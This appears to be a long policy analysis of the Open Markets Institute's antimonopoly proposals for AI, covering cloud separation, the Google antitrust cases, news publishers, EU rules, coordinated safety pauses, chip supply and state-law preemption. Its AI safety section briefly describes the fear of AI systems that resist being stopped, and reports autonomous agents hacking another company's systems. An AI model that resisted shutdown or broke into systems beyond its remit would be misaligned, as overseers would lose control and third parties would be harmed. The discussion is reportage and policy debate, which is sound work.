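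The proposal would change who owns the cloud through structural separation and limit what any owner may do through utility regulation, which means public oversight of access, terms, safety and reliability.

### From demands to legal tools

Lynn's colleagues worked out most of the details. In their 2024 roadmap, von Thun and Hanley matched each threat they saw to a law that might address it. They prefer separation to rules of conduct, because regulators have to design such rules, monitor them and update them as the market changes. In 2013, for example, the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking its promise to offer Windows users a choice of browsers.

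They suggest separating the companies' cloud operations from the rest of their business, AI models from operating systems, and chips from the cloud. Google works in all of these fields, so it would become at least three companies.

Von Thun and Hanley want European merger law to apply a looser test to partnerships. The European Commission can usually act only if an investor gains "decisive influence", which tends to mean at least half the votes. Britain's test is "material influence", which its authority associates with stakes of 25 percent or more, though it once examined Amazon's purchase of 16 percent of Deliveroo. They also want regulators to consider mass hiring, large transfers of data and any requirement to use a particular cloud. However, a looser test alone would not have been enough to catch Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which fell below the EU's and Germany's thresholds.

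The roadmap is more cautious about data than the 2023 report. It suggests that regulators could make dominant companies share data, and it recommends portability, which lets users decide whether to take their data to a competitor. If a government instead declared all of a platform's data public, it would first have to decide who may see a person's searches or location history.

The third report, the Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025), by von Thun and Claire Lavin, spells out the utility proposal. A dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test cloud providers, require their systems to work with one another, collect environmental reports and ensure everyone could buy on the same fair terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to spin off their cloud businesses as independent companies. Governments would buy more from smaller providers and fund some public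 computing for researchers, non-profits and start-ups, but would not try to replace private companies.

As a sign of the danger, the institute cites the 2024 outage in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Splitting Amazon from its cloud business would not have prevented that outage, although stress tests might have limited the damage.

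In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) recommend a similar mixture of utility law, industrial policy and public options. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) points out that EU law already requires energy and telecommunications companies to separate infrastructure from services and to give outsiders fair access, but has no such requirement for the cloud.

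### What separation would do to Google

Google rents out computers through Google Cloud, develops the Gemini models, and distributes them through Search, Android and Gmail. It also owns part of Anthropic, which competes with Gemini and is a customer of Google Cloud. The American Prospect describes structural separation as a remedy for the conflict that arises when one company is supplier, customer, competitor and investor in the same industry.

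When chips are scarce, Google can rent them to Anthropic or keep them for Gemini. Renting them brings in money but helps a rival. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to favour Anthropic over start-ups in which it has no stake. If Google Cloud became an independent company with different shareholders, its managers would gain nothing from Gemini's success beyond the rent Google paid for Gemini's chips.

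The Anthropic shares would need a separate decision. If they went to the new cloud company, it would still have a reason to favour Anthropic over other developers. If Google kept them, the cloud company would be neutral, but Google would still profit from a rival's sales. Google would have to sell the shares to remove both conflicts.

An independent cloud company could still treat its customers unequally. Google and Anthropic would be two of its largest customers, and it might neglect smaller ones to please them, so a regulator would have to set some of the terms. In *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, published in the Financial Times, the institute calls for transparent and consistent prices, a ban on unfair contract terms, and regular audits.

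Equal terms are harder to define when chips are scarce. Suppose the cloud company has 100,000 chips to rent, but Google wants 80,000, Anthropic wants 60,000, and fifty start-ups want 1,000 each, for a total of 190,000. Lynn's rule of serving customers in the order they arrive would favour whoever booked first, probably Google or Anthropic. An auction would favour the richest customers. Cutting every order by the same proportion would give Google about 42,000 chips, Anthropic about 32,000 and each start-up 526, which might be too few to train its model. The regulator could defend any of these rules as equal treatment, and would have to choose one.

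Separation would also have drawbacks. Google designs chips, data centres and models together, so engineers can adapt each to the others. Independent companies can cooperate by contract, as Apple does with its chip manufacturer, but they have to agree in advance on who pays if a design fails. Google can also use its profits from search to build data centres, while an independent cloud company would have to raise money from investors. CoreWeave's growth suggests that investors would provide it, at least during a boom. If the regulator also controlled prices, it could discourage building by setting them too low, or encourage waste by guaranteeing a return on whatever the company spent.

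Separating Google's cloud business would leave Gemini on Android phones and in Google's search results. Von Thun and Hanley trace the companies' lasting power mainly to such products, so their reasoning implies that the cloud is not the most important place to divide Google. Separating models from operating systems would address this advantage more directly, but it would be harder because AI is becoming part of how a phone or a search engine works, and there may be no clear line between the AI and the rest of the product.

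### The case for attacking barriers to entry

In *How to fight monopoly*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) argues instead that the solution is usually to dismantle the barriers that keep new companies out. His main example is Hollywood. Skydance, which had already bought Paramount, completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, leaving the film industry more concentrated than ever. Yet Americans had spent about $8.76 billion at the cinema by mid-November, and independent or specialist studios had made two of the year's ten most popular films. Yglesias considers the threat of a studio monopoly "pretty illusory" because the big studios could not stop A24, Apple or Netflix from making films.

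He contrasts films with industries where the law protects established companies. Many American states require permission to open a new medical facility. Some stop dental hygienists from cleaning teeth without a dentist's involvement, or stop carmakers from selling directly to the public. In these industries, he would repeal the rules before worrying about the companies' size.

Lynn and his colleagues took the opposite view of the merger. According to the Open Markets Institute, Lynn condemned a settlement between Paramount and the state attorneys general who had sued to block the merger, and Courtney Radsch, who directs the institute's Center for Media and Digital Governance, warned that the deal would deepen concentration in the media. Radsch was concerned with jobs, independent journalism and the range of voices, and a good year at the box office is weak evidence about those. But Yglesias's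 evidence counts against the idea that a merger of giants necessarily leaves no room for small producers.

Some barriers to entry in AI are charges and contract terms that cloud companies impose on customers who want to leave. A law against them would make entry easier without breaking up any company, and both Yglesias and the institute could support it. Planning rules and slow grid connections also hold back new data centres, and governments could change both. The largest barrier is the cost of chips and buildings, which repealing rules would not remove. The institute's case for regulation is strongest here, because customers may need protection from companies that few others can afford to challenge. Yglesias's approach is more persuasive for AI models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that newcomers can overtake established companies.

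### The search case

Two lawsuits against Google have tested whether American judges will break up a company after finding that it has an illegal monopoly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had monopolised search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, but ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and to stop signing exclusive distribution contracts. Google can still pay Apple and others to feature its search engine.

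The order also covers generative AI, so Google cannot buy exclusive placement for Gemini as it did for search. Digiday's *Angry and disappointed, if not surprised* reported that the Justice Department welcomed the effort to keep Google from using the same tactics for AI. Google said the ruling confirmed that competition was intense. Kate Brennan, an associate director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, objected that the court had treated generative AI as a "magic solution" and had not seriously examined how Google's power in search helps it in AI.

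The evidence supports parts of both positions. ChatGPT's large lead over Gemini in late 2025 showed that Google's search monopoly had not given the company control of chatbots. But that lead does not prove that Google has lost its hold on search, and Google can use its search engine to introduce people to its AI.

In the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Responds to Google Search Remedies Decision* (2025), Lynn called the order a slap on the wrist, said that it did "nothing to right those wrongs" and urged the government to appeal. Federal and state enforcers did appeal, and MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that they want to overturn the part that lets Google keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. According to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states argue that unless the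 court bans such payments, Google could use the proceeds of its illegal conduct to buy the next round of default positions.

Google is appealing the verdict itself. It argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google and the Justice Department asked the appeals court to hear them as early as December 9, 2026, Law360 reports in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about how to carry out the existing order.

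### The advertising technology case

The second case concerned the software used to sell advertising space on websites. A publisher uses an ad server to manage its space, and an exchange runs auctions in which advertisers bid for it. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and an exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of this market and tied the two products together. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both.

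Brinkema declined to order a breakup on September 2, 2026, and the court released her reasons about two weeks later. Montoya (2026) explains them in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*. Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex, that rules of conduct could achieve the same result, and that divestiture was not a remedy for unlawful tying. She also objected that the government had not secured a buyer. Like Mehta, she considered AI, which she thought might threaten the stability and growth of advertising on the open web.

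Another argument for rules of conduct over a sale was speed. According to Digiday, the rules could take effect within a year, whereas Google would almost certainly have won a delay of any sale while it appealed, which could take years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, welcomed the refusal in *Court's Rejection of Google Ad Tech Breakup Is a Win* (2026).

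In an Open Markets Institute statement on the day of the decision, Lynn said that Brinkema had rejected "the only logical action", and that history would recognise her ruling and Mehta's as "simple acts of cowardice". He made the accusation while acknowledging that her full reasons had not yet appeared. When they did, the institute called the decision an "embarrassing capitulation" that essentially let Google choose its own punishment.

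Montoya also wanted a breakup, but she calls the rules a good first step. Publishers will no longer have to use AdX to reach the advertisers who buy through Google's most popular tool. DFP must work with other exchanges as it does with AdX, and Google may not steer advertisers' bids to its own products unless the advertisers ask it to. But the rules last six years instead of the fifteen the government requested, and they leave out Google's buying platform for large advertisers. Brinkema also rejected almost all the provisions against retaliation.

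These rules are a form of non-discrimination, which Lynn ranks above breakups in his general theory, but his statement does not mention them. He could reasonably object that a temporary order is a poor substitute for a permanent law like the Interstate Commerce Act, especially if publishers remain afraid to complain. Still, his movement can learn from the case whether equal treatment works in a fast, automated market when the gatekeeper keeps all its businesses.

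Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal enforcers have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. In the third case, against Meta, the judge found no illegal monopoly. This record is a bad sign for cloud separation. No American court has found an illegal monopoly in the cloud, and even Amazon, the largest provider, has a much smaller market share than courts normally require for monopoly power. Advocates would probably need Congress to pass a new law. Members have proposed structural separation for digital markets, but Congress has not enacted it.

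### News publishers and AI answers

In the Open Markets Institute's *Federal Court Confirms Google's Monopoly Over Digital Advertising Market*, Lynn had called the 2025 verdict in the advertising case a landmark win for journalism. News publishers were key witnesses, and Montoya reads Brinkema's decision as suggesting that publishers suffered most from the monopoly. The government did not seek compensation for them. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a group of website publishers have brought their own claims in New York. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they oppose Google's attempt to postpone the trial while it appeals.

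Even a fair advertising auction is of little use to a newspaper without visitors. Search engines used to send readers to articles, but now they often answer questions themselves, using what publishers wrote. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of searches that produced an AI summary, and in 15 percent of those that did not. The summaries may account for only part of this gap, because Google tends to show them for questions with short answers. Still, a publisher can lose the reader and the advertising revenue from the visit.

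Some publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their work. News Corp signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued it at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023, and later licensed its articles to Amazon. Such deals favour publishers with large archives and good lawyers over local newspapers, which have little that an AI company needs.

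The Open Markets Institute wants AI companies to obtain consent before using journalism, and wants publishers to be able to bargain collectively with them. The institute says its media centre joined a letter in October 2026 opposing changes that might exempt AI training from Australian copyright law. Sandeep Vaheesan, the institute's legal director, argues in a paper that the US Federal Trade Commission should treat systematic lawbreaking, including copyright violations by AI companies, as unfair competition.

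Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to set prices together, as the book publishers learned in the Amazon dispute, so collective bargaining would need an exemption. The exemption would let small newspapers share a negotiator and jointly threaten to withhold their work, but it might also let the largest publishers dominate the group.

Requiring consent can also harm competition. If every developer must pay for training material, Google can afford it more easily than a start-up, so stronger copyright could protect the companies that Lynn wants to weaken. A collective licence on the same terms for every developer, with lower fees for small ones, would reduce this problem. Newspapers also have little choice about consent if refusing it removes them from search. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' work in its AI answers, including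 whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search.

### Cloud and Android in Europe

The institute has more legal tools in Europe. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules for gatekeepers in advance, so regulators do not have to spend years proving that a company abused its power. The Act's list of covered services includes the cloud but not AI models, and the Commission designated no cloud services in its first round in 2023. It began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025.

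In *Taming the Hyperscalers*, Von Thun and Colville urge the Commission to speed up those two designations and open a separate investigation of Google's cloud. They also want a formal duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access, and a central EU body to oversee dominant providers. They say Europe should then move towards either full separation of ownership or functional separation, in which a company keeps its cloud but runs it as a distinct business. Functional separation would be easier to achieve, but the parent company would still profit from favouring its own products.

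The European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package is a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology. One part of it, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to help Europe build more data centres. The institute warned in *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* that the law would fall short unless it confronted the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Von Thun compared the situation to handing Europe's power grid to three foreign corporations. This comparison is a better argument for building European alternatives than for separation, because a cloud company split off from Amazon would still be American and subject to American law.

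Tech Policy Press' *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance*, which followed an expert roundtable that the institute helped hold, takes a more gradual approach. It describes the EU's existing efforts as broadly right and prioritizes improvements that are clearly achievable in the short term.

Europe is also addressing the part of Google's power that separating its cloud business would not affect. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must let other companies' services work with Android as well as its own do. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants that compete with Gemini. Even if users are free to install a rival assistant, it is a poor substitute for Gemini if it cannot respond to a spoken command or act inside other apps. Equal access would let people choose an assistant on its merits while Google continued to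 own both Android and Gemini. It would also create security risks, because an assistant with deep access to a phone can read private messages and act in the user's name. Regulators would have to distinguish reasonable safeguards from excuses for keeping rivals out.

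## AI safety, rivalry with China and federal policy

Breakups and utility rules concern who controls AI and on what terms. Many researchers and some AI executives worry more that nobody will control it. They fear that an AI system more capable than its makers could pursue goals people never intended and resist attempts to stop it, leading in the worst case to human extinction.

### Ranking monopoly above loss of control

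The Open Markets Institute ranks concentrated power above this fear, though Lynn's colleagues say so more plainly than he does. Anita Jain, its editorial director, argued in a 2026 article that AI's real danger is not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the institute's summary, she sees the danger in Big Tech's inflated economics, its concentrated power, and its use of AI to turn workers and creators into tools that serve machines. In an essay titled *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer, the fellow who warned of an AI crash, complains that even politicians who object to AI's effects on the electric grid or on children accept that it will transform the world.

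The 2023 report Lynn co-wrote treats AI mainly as magnifying harms that monopolists already cause. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that covers AI safety, summarises the report as arguing that concentration limits safety research and accountability, and helps the leading companies shape the rules meant for them. On that view, weakening the monopolies would also make AI safer. In *The Corner 10/21/2025*, a newsletter sent under Lynn's name, the institute described a conference it had held in Brussels on what platforms and AI mean for speech, thought, sovereignty and power.

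Some outsiders are also suspicious of apocalyptic talk about AI. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings misdirection. He observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe an existential threat as if they were only witnessing it and someone else should prevent it. But a company can exaggerate a danger for its own benefit and still be right that the danger exists.

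Barrett also describes events that do not fit the institute's ranking well. In July 2026, swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. In September, Anthropic reported that criminals and state-sponsored groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. Neither harm depended on the developer's market share. A start-up's agents could have broken into the same systems, and a ban on companies favouring their own products would not have stopped them.

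A government can order a small developer to switch off a faulty model, but it will hesitate if hospitals and banks depend on that model and have no substitute. Having several suppliers, as the institute advocates, would therefore also make it easier to shut one down.

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) writes that Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, thinks existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. He objects that such enforcement comes after the harm. If it were enough, he says, it is hard to see why so many organisations write standards in advance for buildings and electrical products. His objection is stronger when the possible harm is worse, because a court cannot compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic as it can the owner of a burnt house.

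### Competition and the pressure to cut corners

More competition could make some of these dangers worse. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher who left the company said that even a careful developer feels pressure to speed up, because others can cut corners to catch up. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes both as evidence of a race to the bottom. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of the industry similarly concludes that competition for supremacy has swept aside voices, systems and personal commitments concerned with safety.

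Having more developers also raises the chance that at least one will release a dangerous system without proper tests. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of doing so in a given year, and ten developers act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The chance is higher if the race also makes each of them less careful.

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the ways rivals can improve safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, which a monopolist could not have arranged. Customers can also leave a careless company only if it has a competitor. And the companies are racing partly to win a monopoly. If the winner expected to run a regulated utility with modest profits, investors would have less reason to fund a rush. That argument fits Lynn's theory well, but limiting profits would do little about races driven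 by scientific prestige or military rivalry.

Two open letters in July 2026 showed how far the AI industry disagrees internally. Scott (2026), writing in Truthout, describes an appeal from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others for wider use of open models, which anyone can download and modify. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. Four days after the appeal, employees of leading AI companies organised a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. In its 2025 filing on AI policy, the institute also called for the government to invest in open models as a check on Big Tech. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so open models make misuse harder to stop.

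### The antitrust exemption

Developers could relieve the pressure by agreeing to slow down together. In a 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why the company's lawyers might advise against such an agreement.

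Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement to stop making and releasing products.

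The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the developer has dealt with the problem and met set safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that anyone will pause. If the companies sign a contract with one another, they risk per se treatment. In an intermediate version, each company contracts separately with a common auditor who can trigger a pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification and penalties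 for cheating, would also prove an unlawful agreement.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might see catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out. It would also risk triple damages, and a friendly federal agency could not stop state attorneys general from suing.

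In his March article, Felstead suggests amending the law on joint research to cover pauses with specific safety triggers and time limits, rather than creating a general exemption. The law limits damages but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Without Congress, the Justice Department could review a particular plan and say in a letter whether it intended to challenge it. According to ProMarket, the department issued several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic to medical suppliers who wanted to work together.

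Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

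Daniel Hanley, the institute's senior legal analyst, and Arnav Rao, who leads its AI policy work, replied for the institute in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They reject the request as "a ruse" and argue that companies can coordinate on safety without an exemption, through a standards body that represents a broad range of interests and works under government supervision. They say this body would set clear safeguards for frontier AI while preserving competition.

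This position is less radical than it may sound. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, most of whom opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A standards body can also shut out newcomers unintentionally. If it required $20 million of tests for every new model, Google could easily absorb the cost, but a start-up might give up. The body could avoid this by matching the tests to a model's capabilities, but the largest companies know most about those capabilities and would strongly influence the choice of tests.

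Hanley and Rao's plan also depends on whether the supervised standards are binding. If they are voluntary, the least careful developer can ignore them, and a rule that everyone must stop at some point is still an agreement among competitors, as it was among the engineers. If the government makes them binding, a company that obeys them is following the law and needs no exemption. Lawfare published a proposal for a body to set such standards, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers govern themselves by binding rules that the government can approve or change.

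Any such plan requires trust in the supervisor. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) calls for independent standards and audits because he does not want the White House to control the regulator. Hanley and Rao present their proposal as a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. But the danger could arrive before a better administration does, and an industry-run pause would need less from the government, despite its risks to competition.

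### *End of the Line* and the chip supply

The companies' defenders also argue that the United States will lose the AI race to China if it restrains or breaks up its largest technology companies. Lynn had thought about monopoly and national security long before this argument arose, focusing on supply.

His first book, *End of the Line* (2005), begins with the September 1999 earthquake in Taiwan, which killed about 2,500 people and cut off the supply of semiconductors from the island's factories. Within days, computer makers such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard were closing assembly lines in the United States and sending workers home. Lynn argues that American companies had split up the work of the traditional factory and spread it around the world, often relying on a single supplier for a part and keeping little stock. Each company saved money, but together they built a system in which one disaster,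 war or political dispute could stop production on several continents. No manager had reason to pay for a second supplier if competitors did not.

Two decades later the chip industry is even more concentrated. Felstead notes that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has a "near monopoly" on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to make those chips. Nvidia, Google and Amazon compete in designing AI chips, but all three rely on TSMC to manufacture them, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's may still depend on the same factories.

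Lynn's argument applies very well to the supply of chips, which will keep flowing as long as one of several factories survives, so every independent factory makes the supply more secure. Antimonopoly policy is a less natural answer to loss of control over AI, because preventing a dangerous release requires every developer to behave safely, and each additional developer adds risk.

Breaking up Google would not create another TSMC, however. A second source of advanced chips would need government money or a rule that large buyers divide their orders, and either would raise costs. The bottleneck also gives Washington power. Freethink's *Governing AGI* says that the United States banned exports of high-performance chips and some chip-making tools to China in October 2022, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China chip-making equipment. Such controls work because there are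 so few suppliers. If five countries made machines as good as ASML's, the world's chip supply would be more resilient, but American export controls would be much weaker.

### Whether the United States needs its giants

The Open Markets Institute answered the China argument in its March 2025 filing on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It objected to making American dominance the goal and to equating innovation with the protection of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. It argued that such companies innovate less than start-ups because their bureaucracies discourage risk, and that they deter innovation elsewhere by buying or hiring away potential rivals. It also warned that if government offices, hospitals and banks all depend on a few suppliers, an enemy who disables one supplier can harm a whole society.

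In the filing, the institute still promised an AI industry that "leads the world", which it proposed to achieve through antitrust enforcement, public computing and open models. In July the Open Markets Institute joined more than 90 other groups in *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*, published the day before the administration was due to release its own plan. *Fighting for Democracy Amid the AI Race*, by Lynn's colleagues von Thun and Stienon, adds the political objection that governments that treat AI policy as a race to win may hand control of critical technology to corporations, and so damage the democratic values they hope to defend.

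The history of AI gives only mixed support to the claim about innovation. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, used it to build the first hugely popular chatbot. This fits the idea that a dominant company hesitates to disturb a profitable business. However, Google also paid for basic research that others could use, and OpenAI needed billions from Microsoft to go further. Chilson (2025), the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, gave Congress a more optimistic account, telling it that competition in the industry is vibrant and that the United States leads the world.

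The best argument for keeping the giants intact is the cost of developing AI. The institute's own filing cites plans by leading companies to invest about $1 trillion in AI over five years. But the cost justifies large investments more than it justifies ownership by any particular company. If Google Cloud became an independent company, American developers could still rent its chips. Defenders of the giants would have to show that separation would slow engineering or investment enough for the United States to lose its lead over China.

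The progress of Chinese developers complicates both sides' arguments. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less access to advanced chips, released a model that came close to the best American ones. Other Chinese developers have followed with open models that remain some months behind the leaders. This progress suggests that a country can compete without matching Silicon Valley's spending, which supports the institute's argument. But it also shortens the time the United States would have to recover if a breakup slowed its leading companies for a year or two. China also has giants, including Alibaba, so its progress does not prove that small companies do better.

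The institute's security argument also needs qualifying, because ten American developers are harder to disable than two but give foreign spies ten sets of model weights to steal, and some will have weak defences. A policy that spreads AI among more companies would have to include security requirements for the small ones, which again raises the question of whether they can afford to comply.

### Preemption of state laws

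Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so many of the binding American rules come from the states. Preemption would let federal law or policy override them. Supporters argue that developers cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, and that the delay caused by trying would help China. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

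President Trump then pursued part of the same goal without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The White House followed it in March 2026 with a legislative framework. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, said the framework protected AI companies instead of people.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own plan the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the company's idea of "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main provisions of recent and pending laws in California, New York and Illinois into federal law and stop the states from adding their own.

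According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the executive order also required the FTC to explain how its power over unfair or deceptive practices could override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out a Colorado law, which the state has since revised. The FTC issued its proposal on July 1, 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. Under the proposal, the FTC would pursue companies that secretly steer an AI system towards goals other than those its users request or reasonably expect, including ideological ones.

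Lynn's colleagues at the Open Markets Institute's Center for Media and Digital Governance asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. In *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight*, they argue that a policy statement cannot broadly override state laws without proper rulemaking or permission from Congress. They also argue that state laws on transparency, discrimination and safety do not require AI systems to give false answers, and that there is no single objective standard of accuracy because every answer reflects the developer's choices about data and design. Karina Montoya, who manages the center's programme, said the proposal "invents a legal conflict that doesn't exist".

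An example supports her. Suppose a state requires the maker of a hiring tool to correct it for bias against older applicants. The maker changes the scores, and the FTC suspects deception. If the maker tells its customers about the correction, it can obey the state without deceiving anybody. Because the proposal focuses on undisclosed goals, a true conflict with state law is hard to find.

State Attorneys General (2026) likewise urged the FTC not to adopt the statement, which they said rested on the flawed premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more sympathetic and agreed that some state laws raise free-speech problems. But it asked the agency to show restraint, since a federal regulator who decides what counts as accurate can also threaten free speech.

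In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law*, published by The Capitol Forum in late September 2026, the antimonopoly lawyer Zephyr Teachout wrote that AI companies were still pushing Congress for a moratorium on enforcing state laws. She connects this to their requests for an antitrust exemption and a special AI regulator, all of which she thinks would free them from ordinary law. Until Congress acts, the administration has to rely on lawsuits and pressure, because neither an executive order nor an FTC policy statement repeals a state law. The institute has joined a brief asking a federal appeals court to uphold California's requirement that AI companies disclose information about their training data.

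The institute's objections to the FTC do not address a problem that preemption poses for antimonopolists. Google can afford to comply with differing state laws more easily than a start-up can, and the same is true of stronger copyright. A single federal law with lighter duties for small developers would reduce that advantage. But if the largest companies helped write the law and it also barred the states from going further, no state could correct its mistakes.
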